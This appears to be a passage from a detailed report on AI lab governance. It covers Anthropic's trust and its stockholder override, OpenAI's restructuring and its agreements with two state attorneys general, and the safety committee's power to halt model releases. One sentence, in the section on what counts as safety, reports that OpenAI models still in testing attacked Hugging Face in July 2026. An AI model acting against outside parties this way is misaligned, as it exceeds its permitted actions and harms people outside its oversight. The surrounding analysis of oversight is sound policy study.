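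That agreement governs the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, it uses the same amendment process as the certificate and the trust's main contracts with the company, so the same percentages probably apply. The agreement might require the trustees to give up their stock if enough stockholders demanded it, or let stockholders replace the trustees with people who would agree to give it up. Either term would let stockholders override the trust without contradicting the certificate.

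This would also reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call the override a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of investors can dismiss the trust. A summary of the paper adds that the investors could remove the directors the trust had elected. The certificate does not give stockholders that power, but the trust agreement may. Another summary, Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, describes the required majority as unspecified. That is accurate only for the trust agreement, because the certificate's thresholds have been public since 2024.

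### The claim that the trust was powerless

Before obtaining the certificate, AI Lab Watch had argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said publicly that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how many stockholders it would take. If a few large investors held most of the votes, they might easily reach a supermajority, and the trust would then keep its powers only as long as it did nothing they disliked. The late election of the first director added to the suspicion, as did the right of the company and some long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust, which looked like another way to subvert it.

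The certificate answered some of this. The post's author, who was not a corporate lawyer, found no major problems in the text and called this "a small positive update". The author judged the thresholds that applied until November 2025 fairly low and could not assess the later ones without knowing who owned the voting stock. But the 75% board requirement seemed to offer strong protection once the trust had elected three directors. In later comments, the author tentatively described the thresholds as very reasonable. An independent person had also said that the enforcement right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. The author had not verified this, though it fits Delaware's purpose-trust statute.

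Anthropic and the trust's designers said they had deliberately allowed stockholders to overrule the trustees. Morley and colleagues called the override "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions, and Anthropic argued that few people get a structure this new right on the first attempt. A purpose trust whose members choose one another could drift from its purpose or make a disastrous mistake, with no voters to correct it. The designers therefore made an override possible and raised its threshold over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

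Fried and Reiter cite the history of Ben & Jerry's in defense of the override. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how those directors announced in 2021 that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI's board of 2023 another case of guardians who harmed investors and defeated their own aims.

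Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's trustees would avoid this fate because investors could remove them. He expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly opposed a plan, which is what the critics feared. Fried and AI Lab Watch agree that an override can restrain trustees without being used, but they disagree about whether that is good. The override makes the company safer if trustees are more likely to make a rash decision than investors are to block a necessary one. But if the main danger is that investors will resist a costly delay, the override weakens the trust when it is most needed.

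It is unclear from the two failures which danger is greater. Ben & Jerry's directors were defending a political position that Unilever's investors could reasonably consider outside the company's business, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm the investors too. OpenAI's board lost mainly because the company's staff threatened to leave. An override would have let OpenAI's investors vote the directors out, but it would not have kept the staff working for a board they rejected. Fried himself said Anthropic's arrangement had not been tested.

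Under the published terms, the trust could elect directors over investors' objections, so "powerless" was too strong a description. After November 2025, investors could override the trust only with broad support among the founders or nearly all the general votes. The trust was weakest against an alliance of founders and investors, which is also the most likely opposition to delaying a launch that management wants. Up to the end of 2025, however, the trust's limited influence was due at least as much to the seats it had left unfilled as to the override, which stockholders had not publicly used.

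### What stayed unpublished

The trust agreement was the most important missing document. In 2024, AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic to publish it, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. It also asked Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the trust promptly. The agreement was still not public in October 2026, according to loops. Without it, outsiders could not confirm how stockholders might end the trust, how large a stake they needed to enforce it, or whether it had further rules for choosing trustees.

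The distribution of votes was also unclear in 2024. Some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and AI Lab Watch gave up trying to work out from public information which investors held which kind. The public therefore knew what percentage an override required, but not how many investors would have to cooperate to reach it.

Another confidential document, the Investors' Rights Agreement, could limit what the trust's directors did once they had a majority. According to loops, earlier versions of the certificate required certain board decisions, listed in the agreement, to have the support of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of all directors. The trust's three directors would make up only 60% of a five-member board, so without the support of the preferred stockholders' director they would need one more vote. The public could not see the list, and so could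 not know whether it included dismissing the chief executive.

The trust also appears to be a party to a Voting Agreement that Anthropic had not published. loops points out that this contract might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, the election of Kreps and Hastings would be weaker evidence of the trustees' own judgment than Anthropic's announcements suggested.

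## The restructuring of OpenAI, December 2024 to October 2025

While Anthropic's trust was gaining the right to elect most of the company's board, OpenAI's directors were preparing to end their nonprofit's control of the business. News of the plan broke in September 2024, and OpenAI (2024) published its proposal on December 27. Under the proposal, the for-profit subsidiary would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and run OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

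Under this plan the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder. It would have lost its sole power to appoint the directors and its power to dismiss the chief executive, which it had used in 2023. Fortune (2024) also expected changes to the limits on investors' returns and to the licensing exception that kept investors from profiting from AGI. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough capital in its existing form, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

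OpenAI's latest investors had also given it a financial reason to restructure. In late 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with shares, no caps on profits and possibly board seats for investors, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. If the nonprofit's directors had kept the caps, OpenAI could have had to repay the $6.6 billion. As Mint describes them, the terms did not require the nonprofit to give up control, so OpenAI could later meet them with the nonprofit still in control.

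### The objections and the May 2025 reversal

Some of the first objections came from former OpenAI employees. Miles Brundage, its former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights. Brundage also worried that a rich nonprofit would give the company cover to become a "normal company", when the mission ought to shape the company's own decisions about pricing and safety.

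The price the nonprofit would receive for giving up control also looked low. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a January 2025 report that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October, and it was reportedly raising money at $340 billion, so the stake would have been between 9% and 19% of the company. In February, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Such rights would protect the sitting directors from any hostile buyer, whether or not the directors used the rights to protect the mission.

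In April, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that building AGI is only a means to that end. It also argued that control over how the company develops AGI was so important to this purpose that the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty by giving up that control. This argument applies whatever the size of the nonprofit's stake, because a charity that exists to steer a technology cannot easily buy back the ability to steer it.

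On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its caps on returns. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

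OpenAI credited the reversal to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It repeated this explanation ten days later in a letter to California's attorney general, which also called its critics "detractors" (OpenAI, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states more bluntly that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. Both could have gone to court to protect the charity's purpose, but neither needed to do so to make OpenAI abandon the central feature of its plan.

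The May announcement did not define control. In a second letter, dated May 12, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless its charter gave them one. Without that duty, the company could trade off the mission against profit even if the nonprofit chose every director.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, as soon as she learned of OpenAI's plans. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and focused on whether the mission would take priority over profit, whether the nonprofit would have control, and whether it would be treated fairly in both money and access to technology.

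Some outside groups wanted Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta to refuse the restructuring altogether. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a later plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The consumer advocacy group argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit held on paper.

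The attorneys general chose to negotiate. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced a statement of no objection the next day, when the restructuring closed. These two documents, the restructuring agreements, contain the 20 concessions that Not For Private Gain counted. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bases Bonta's agreement not to object on the information OpenAI supplied, so OpenAI did not meet the conditions if it left out material facts. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under it.

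### Who received what

The restructuring renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and replaced the old profit shares with stock in OpenAI Group. Based on the percentages below, which come from OpenAI, the Foundation's reported stake of $130 billion implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
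| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

All of them now hold stock that rises in value with the company, without a cap. Altman reportedly received none, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit owned about 2% of the old subsidiary's equity, in addition to its claim to profits above the caps.

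The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares later on fixed terms. It gets shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that mark when the warrant expires. A tenfold rise in the share price from its level at closing would make the company worth about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares in the meantime. Going by OpenAI's description, the Foundation would apparently get nothing if the price passed the mark in 2035 but fell back below it by 2040.

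OpenAI did not publish how many shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant. If the warrant accounts for the $26.8 billion in share rights that the Foundation held at the end of 2025, it was worth about a fifth as much as the Foundation's stock. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards fast growth, since the Foundation loses it if growth is too slow, and that this could influence the Foundation's decisions about releasing models.

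Besides stock, Microsoft gained the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI. Its earlier licenses did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's directors decided when OpenAI had achieved it. Now an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration that OpenAI has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies such a declaration or until 2030, whichever comes first. In return, Microsoft gave up its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its privileged position as supplier of computing power, though OpenAI still committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

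The change to the AGI clause removed a control right that did not depend on shares. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The Foundation can now affect what happens to AGI only through its powers over directors and over safety and security decisions.

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's votes come from OpenAI Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's nonvoting shares of the same name. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

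The Foundation's "sole" power applies only to appointing directors. Transformer's account of the deal extends it to removing them, but both attorneys general were careful not to. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites Article V of OpenAI Group's charter, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than one-third of the board in any 12-month period. Anthropic's other stockholders have no comparable vote over the directors the trust elects.

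If each share carried one vote and every holder voted, investors would have needed about 67% of the votes at closing to use this power against the Foundation. Holders other than the Foundation had 74%, so about nine-tenths of their votes would have had to favor removal. The Foundation could not have blocked a removal with its own 26%, but it would have needed allies with only about another 7%. Microsoft's support would have been enough.

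OpenAI Group had seven directors at closing, so investors could have removed two within a year, and the Foundation would have chosen their replacements. Not For Private Gain still calls the removal power a weakness, because investors could use it against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. Directors who want to keep their seats may be more cautious about annoying investors, even if investors rarely gather enough votes to remove anyone.

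Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 instead require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which draws on an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness.

The new rule made little difference at first. OpenAI Group had six non-employee directors at closing, so four could dismiss Altman, whereas a majority of the nonprofit's eight-member board would have been five. The rule matters more if the board grows. With eight outside directors and Altman, dismissing him would take six votes instead of the five needed for a simple majority. If the existing directors opposed the dismissal, the Foundation would then have to replace more of them to get a new chief executive.

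### Consent and notice

The Foundation can block some corporate acts without replacing anyone. While it holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the part of its charter that states its mission
- sell material assets of the business as a whole, or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and changes of control
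- issue more Class N stock
- issue or create other stock with votes in director elections, with exceptions for Class B common stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

Most of these rights protect the Foundation's control. Without them, OpenAI Group could create a second class of stock that also appointed directors, or merge into a company whose charter had no Class N. The exceptions let OpenAI Group authorize more Class B stock and issue it in acquisitions. Their wording suggests that Class B could carry votes in director elections under some conditions, perhaps if the Foundation gave up its stock, but the memorandum does not describe those conditions.

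The list leaves ordinary business to the company, including budgets, customer contracts, lobbying and the choice of chief executive. It also excludes the issue of new shares that carry no vote on directors, which can reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company but not its power to appoint the board. A separate arrangement covers safety decisions and allows the Foundation's safety committee to halt a release.

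The Foundation's consent rights protect the mission only if the Foundation is willing to refuse. The agreements therefore require it to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter, a charter amendment that materially weakens Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The list does not mention voluntary surrender of the Class N stock, though that would presumably count as a change of control.

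The notice must contain all the material facts, or the attorney general can treat it as never filed, so OpenAI cannot start the notice period with a vague letter. The attorney general may also hire experts to study the transaction at the Foundation's expense. This is much stronger than the five days' notice that Anthropic must give its trust before certain share sales, because the recipient is a public official who can sue. But the attorney general has no veto, so to stop a transaction that the Foundation favored, the state would have to persuade a court within a few weeks or convince the Foundation to wait.

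The memorandum also requires senior OpenAI Group staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation board's strategy committee to be available twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. For its own oversight, the Foundation can call on OpenAI Group's employees, research and models free of charge, to the extent it reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

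### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman and Taylor, were also OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. The agreements bar the committee's chair from the company's board but let him attend its meetings as an observer and receive the information its directors regularly get.

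This arrangement weakens every right described above. If OpenAI Group's board voted unanimously to merge with another company, the Foundation would still have to approve, but seven of the eight people deciding would already have voted for the merger. The power to remove directors is even more awkward to use, because these seven would have to vote to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's control becomes "effectively meaningless". That control would then mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

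The seven directors have different legal duties in the two votes, however. As Foundation directors, they owe their duties to the mission and the public, and an attorney general can take them to court for neglecting the mission. A director might therefore support a merger on the OpenAI Group board as a good deal for stockholders, then have to oppose it on the Foundation board. The agreements require annual training on these separate duties, which OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Training alone seems unlikely to make many directors reverse their own votes.

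The agreements also require that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the safety committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, as Not For Private Gain complained. If one of the seven directors on both boards left the company's board and nobody else joined, six of the Foundation's eight directors would still sit on both. The other two could ask questions, put objections on record and alert the attorneys general, but could not outvote the six.

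A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain questioned whether some directors whom OpenAI already called independent would meet a strict version of this test, because they had dealings with OpenAI through other organizations.

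### Did the nonprofit give up more than it received?

Jennings presented the deal as a successful defense of the nonprofit, which kept its mission, its power to choose the company's directors and its authority over safety. The new company had to adopt the same mission. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, welcomed an arrangement that left a nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It planned to commit $25 billion, initially to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI's risks.

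There is a good case for this view if the alternative was the December 2024 plan. That plan offered the nonprofit a smaller stake and no special votes, and it would have ended most oversight by the attorneys general, who supervise charities but not ordinary companies. Even Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement. It added that state oversight might be closer in practice than before 2025, since the officials now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings to ask about them.

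The nonprofit lost a great deal in the restructuring. The mission used to take priority in every decision, but now that priority is explicit only for decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision outside that category. If a law would protect the public but cost OpenAI Group money, the company's directors could weigh stockholders' profits in deciding whether to lobby against it, and the Foundation would have no consent right over the decision.

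OpenAI's 2018 charter, a policy statement separate from OpenAI Group's legal charter, illustrates the same loss. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter's principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company.

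A scholar of nonprofit accountability raises a related worry in Mint. In its tax form for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement it had used a year earlier. That looks bad for a charity that was about to become responsible for safety at a $500 billion company. The legal effect is probably small, because the restructuring agreements rely on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the tax form did not change.

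Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's statement, explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* why people judge the deal so differently. People who think OpenAI was already behaving like an ordinary company with a nonprofit attached will see a large improvement, while those who compare the outcome with what the founders promised in 2015 will see a catastrophe. The events of November 2023 support the first group's view that the nonprofit had little practical control. They are weaker evidence of what the nonprofit was entitled to keep, since a right that its holder once failed to use well may still be valuable later.

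Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. The nonprofit would have received everything beyond that, whereas its new stock entitles it to 26% of all returns. Leaving aside the warrant, later share issues and the nonprofit's small earlier holding, the two claims are worth the same when total returns reach about $1.35 trillion. At $1 trillion, the new stock would bring the Foundation $260 billion and the old claim would bring nothing. At $5 trillion, the new stock would bring $1.3 trillion and the old claim $4 trillion.

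So the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, in exchange for a much larger share if the company did only ordinarily well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Transformer cites, argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, because OpenAI could be worth trillions if AGI goes well. His argument is strongest if the caps were low, but the planned increases of 20% a year would have raised them about sixfold in a decade, making the nonprofit's old claim much less likely to pay.

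Jennings's advisers at Moelis analyzed the transaction, and Bonta agreed not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The public has much less information because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that its investors gave up or the full terms of the Foundation's warrant.

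## What the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may do

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave up the mission's priority in most of OpenAI Group's decisions but kept it for decisions about safety and security. Five paragraphs of California's memorandum set the terms, and each has a counterpart in Delaware's statement of no objection. These terms limit what OpenAI Group's directors may consider, let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee block some of the company's actions, and entitle the Foundation to information and staff.

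### Directors may consider only the mission

Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". According to Not For Private Gain, this rule is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval.

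Suppose that delaying a model by three months would lose OpenAI Group $2 billion in revenue but halve a small risk that criminals would misuse the model. The directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh the lost revenue against the benefit to the public, and a court would probably accept either decision. OpenAI Group's directors must disregard the lost revenue. Minutes showing that they released the model because stockholders wanted the income would be evidence of a breach. An Anthropic director could properly cite the stockholders' wish for income as one consideration among several.

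The rule also eases a problem with the overlapping boards. A director who serves on both must put the mission first in both roles on safety issues, so the two sets of legal duties no longer conflict there, as they might over a merger, although the director's business ties and personal loyalties remain.

However, directors who want to release a model can argue that the mission favors release. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has suggested broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe, and quotes Altman and Pachocki, now chief scientist, on the safety benefits of distributing power widely. A director might also argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. These arguments are all about the mission but also suit stockholders, so a court would struggle to distinguish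 a director who sincerely believed them from one who was thinking about the share price.

The mission's wording makes this harder because it does not explicitly mention safety, as a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) points out. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution", which supports a stricter reading, but that description comes from a press release.

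Paragraph 8 also mentions only directors. Managers and staff make most decisions about how to test and monitor models, and they will follow the rule only if the board turns it into company policy and checks that they comply.

### The approval right and the power to halt a release

Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board and keeps the authority the board gave it in September 2024. That authority includes overseeing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" across the Foundation and the companies it controls. The Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

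Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require mitigation measures, including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safeguards to capabilities, calls for stronger protection. OpenAI writes that policy, so without this clause management could set a lenient threshold and then argue that the committee had no grounds to object to a model that met it. The paragraph does not let the committee waive a threshold that a model has failed to meet.

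An approval right is stronger than a power to order a halt if the committee is slow or divided, because the company has to wait for a decision. If the committee can only order a halt, the release goes ahead unless its members meet, agree and act in time. The word "effective" leaves some doubt about whether the contract requires OpenAI Group to ask before each release or only lets the committee stop one.

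Either power is quicker and less drastic than replacing OpenAI Group's directors. The committee can apply its own judgment to a single model without anyone at the company losing their job.

But the approval right has a weaker legal basis than the right to appoint directors, which is attached to the Foundation's Class N stock under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. The approval right comes from a contract between two organizations with nearly the same directors, who could agree to change it. California's attorney general must promptly receive the contract and any material amendments, and the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, although it requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a material weakening of its Class N stock.

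It is also unclear whether the Foundation's full board can overrule the committee. The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with practice before the restructuring. As OpenAI described that practice in September 2024, the committee and the full board shared the power to delay a release. But paragraph 11 names only the committee. If the older practice still applies, the other directors might be able to release a model that the committee wanted to stop.

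Even if the directors cannot overrule the committee's decisions, they may be able to replace its members. The memorandum named Zico Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee him the post afterward. Only the chair must stay off OpenAI Group's board. The requirement to notify the attorney general covers changes to the committee's authority but does not mention its membership. If members blocked a release, the directors could therefore perhaps replace them without first telling the attorney general. The directors would still owe their duties to the mission, and replacing members for that reason would risk a lawsuit.

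### One release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI Group has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, and management wants to release it in two weeks. Tests put the model just below the level that would require stronger safeguards, but some committee members think the testers had too little time.

The table traces this model through the process. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the role of the Safety Advisory Group, a body within the company. The later steps follow from the memorandum.

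| Step | What happens | Unpublished document behind the step |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work | None for the basic procedure, which is in the public Preparedness Framework |
| Management's safety advisers | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient; it raises no objection | None for the group's role, which is in the same framework |
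| The committee's review | Management presents the results, and the committee asks for longer tests | The approval contract and the board's 2024 consent, which may settle what management must submit and when |
| A halt | The committee requires OpenAI Group to hold the model until the testers finish | The 2024 consent, which may settle how many members must agree and whether the full board can overrule them |
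| Management refuses | The Foundation seeks a court order or replaces directors | The approval contract, which may settle who can sue, where, and for what remedy |

The published documents therefore explain management's part of the process much better than the committee's. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The framework did not reflect the committee's power to require mitigations or the fact that the committee belongs to the Foundation.

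The missing details could determine whether the committee can act before a release. If the contract requires OpenAI Group to submit every major model a month before release, the committee has time to request more tests and study the results. If management instead decides which releases raise a safety question, the committee might not learn about a model until its launch is announced.

If management refused to hold back the model, OpenAI Group's board could order it to comply and dismiss the chief executive if he did not. If the board sided with management, the Foundation could replace the directors, or sue OpenAI Group for breach of contract and ask a judge to forbid the release. The Foundation's full board would probably have to authorize either step, and most of its members would also sit on the company board that had just sided with management. The memorandum does not give the committee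 its own lawyers or a right to sue in its own name, although the unpublished documents might.

A court order would come too late if OpenAI had already published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded. If customers reach the model only through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can withdraw it, so an order obtained a week after launch would still limit the harm.

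### What counts as safety and security

The mission-only duty and the approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which has no public definition. Paragraph 8 comes closest to defining it, because it extends the mission-only duty to everything the committee's members do in that role. Not For Private Gain treats this as part of the attorneys general's definition. Paragraph 8 would help the committee once it had taken up a matter, since OpenAI Group's directors could not easily reply that the matter was really commercial. But it is circular as a guide to which matters the committee may take up, because the committee's authority itself covers "safety and security".

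Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is plainly a safety decision. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is harder to classify, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. Such a contract helps determine how people will use a powerful model, but the company could call it an ordinary sale of an existing product. A cut to a safety team's budget is similarly hard to classify. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and other users. This commitment comes directly after the committee's power to halt, which suggests that "safety" includes harm to individuals as well as catastrophes, though the paragraph containing the commitment gives the committee no role.

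Training and internal use are the most important uncertain cases, because a model can do damage before its release. The OpenAI models that attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 were still in testing.

The text gives good support for including training and internal use among the activities the committee may control. The committee oversees model "development" as well as deployment, and training is part of development. The approval right covers safety and security actions "as described above", which seems to refer to both development and deployment. The Preparedness Framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally and calls for a stop to further development in some circumstances, so the company already treats internal use and development as safety matters.

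On the other hand, the only halt the memorandum mentions is a halt to a release. The phrase "up to and including" could mean that this is the committee's strongest measure and that it cannot stop a training run. OpenAI's public account of the practice before the restructuring also centered on releases. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company.

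The broader reading fits the words better, but it would be hard to apply. A release is a single event that a committee can approve or refuse, but training and internal testing involve thousands of smaller decisions about computers, network access and monitoring, which committee members could not approve one by one. To control this work, they would need to set conditions in advance, such as a rule that no model above a certain capability may run without monitoring, and they would need a way to check whether staff follow them.

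### The chair's access and the company's staff

The chair's observer rights at OpenAI Group, set out in paragraph 10, cover meetings of the board and its committees. He receives the directors' regular papers and any other information they get about the safety and security of AI. Because he is not a director of the company, he owes its stockholders no director's duties, and he can hear management's commercial case for a release without having to act on it.

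The chair's access depends on what the company's board learns. If staff discover a serious flaw and management does not report it to the board, paragraph 10 gives him no right to hear about it. The old nonprofit board had the same problem in 2023.

The paragraph also gives these rights to the chair alone. Paul Christiano is the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which he joined on September 9, 2026, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and observe OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI had promised the second such director an observer's seat, but the memorandum does not require one or specify what information he should receive.

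The committee could learn much more by using the Foundation's right, under paragraph 13, to free use of OpenAI Group's staff, research and models. A Support and Services Agreement is to set out the details, and OpenAI Group cannot end it without the Foundation's written consent. In principle, the Foundation could ask for a full-time team of engineers to test unreleased models for the committee. If the company called the request unreasonable, the Foundation's board would make the final decision. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right because Anthropic may refuse some of their requests.

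The company's duty to provide resources does not mention the safety committee, however, so the Foundation could use all of the company's help for its charitable projects. The committee would have to persuade the full board to request staff, which the board is not obliged to do. Access to research and intellectual property must also preserve their value, which could give the company a reason to restrict what outside experts see. The agreement itself is unpublished.

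Staff borrowed from OpenAI Group would know its systems well but would depend on it for their pay and future careers. The Foundation could avoid this conflict by hiring its own staff. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called for the committee to have full-time staff and consulting experts, because it thought part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees alone. By September 2026 it had found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

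### Who can enforce the terms

The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, although a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies signed for the Foundation. If the company ignored the committee, the state's most direct claim under the memorandum would therefore be against the Foundation, for failing to provide the oversight it had promised. The Foundation would then have to use its own rights to make the company comply. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a San Francisco judge would have to choose the remedy.

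The attorneys general also have general authority over charities, which in California covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

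A commercial motive would be hard to prove. A court would probably hesitate to overrule a committee that had studied the test results and honestly concluded that a model was safe, even if other experts disagreed. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons for important decisions in writing when it makes them. These records would make commercial motives easier to detect and might discourage members from acting on them.

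The two offices also have little relevant experience. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that state intervention in a corporation's charter "does not happen often" (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). When it does, it usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit hospitals.

Members of the public have no comparable right to enforce the agreements. They are not parties to the memorandum, whose terms apply only to its parties, and neither charity law nor PBC law generally lets them sue. The Foundation's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and if each of them could sue, the Foundation might face endless and contradictory lawsuits. But relying on a public official means that nobody else can readily step in if the official does nothing. California's attorney general and the Foundation can also end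 the memorandum at any time by written agreement. OpenAI Group's stockholders might be able to sue over a breach of its certificate of incorporation, but few are likely to object if the directors give too much weight to stockholders' profits.

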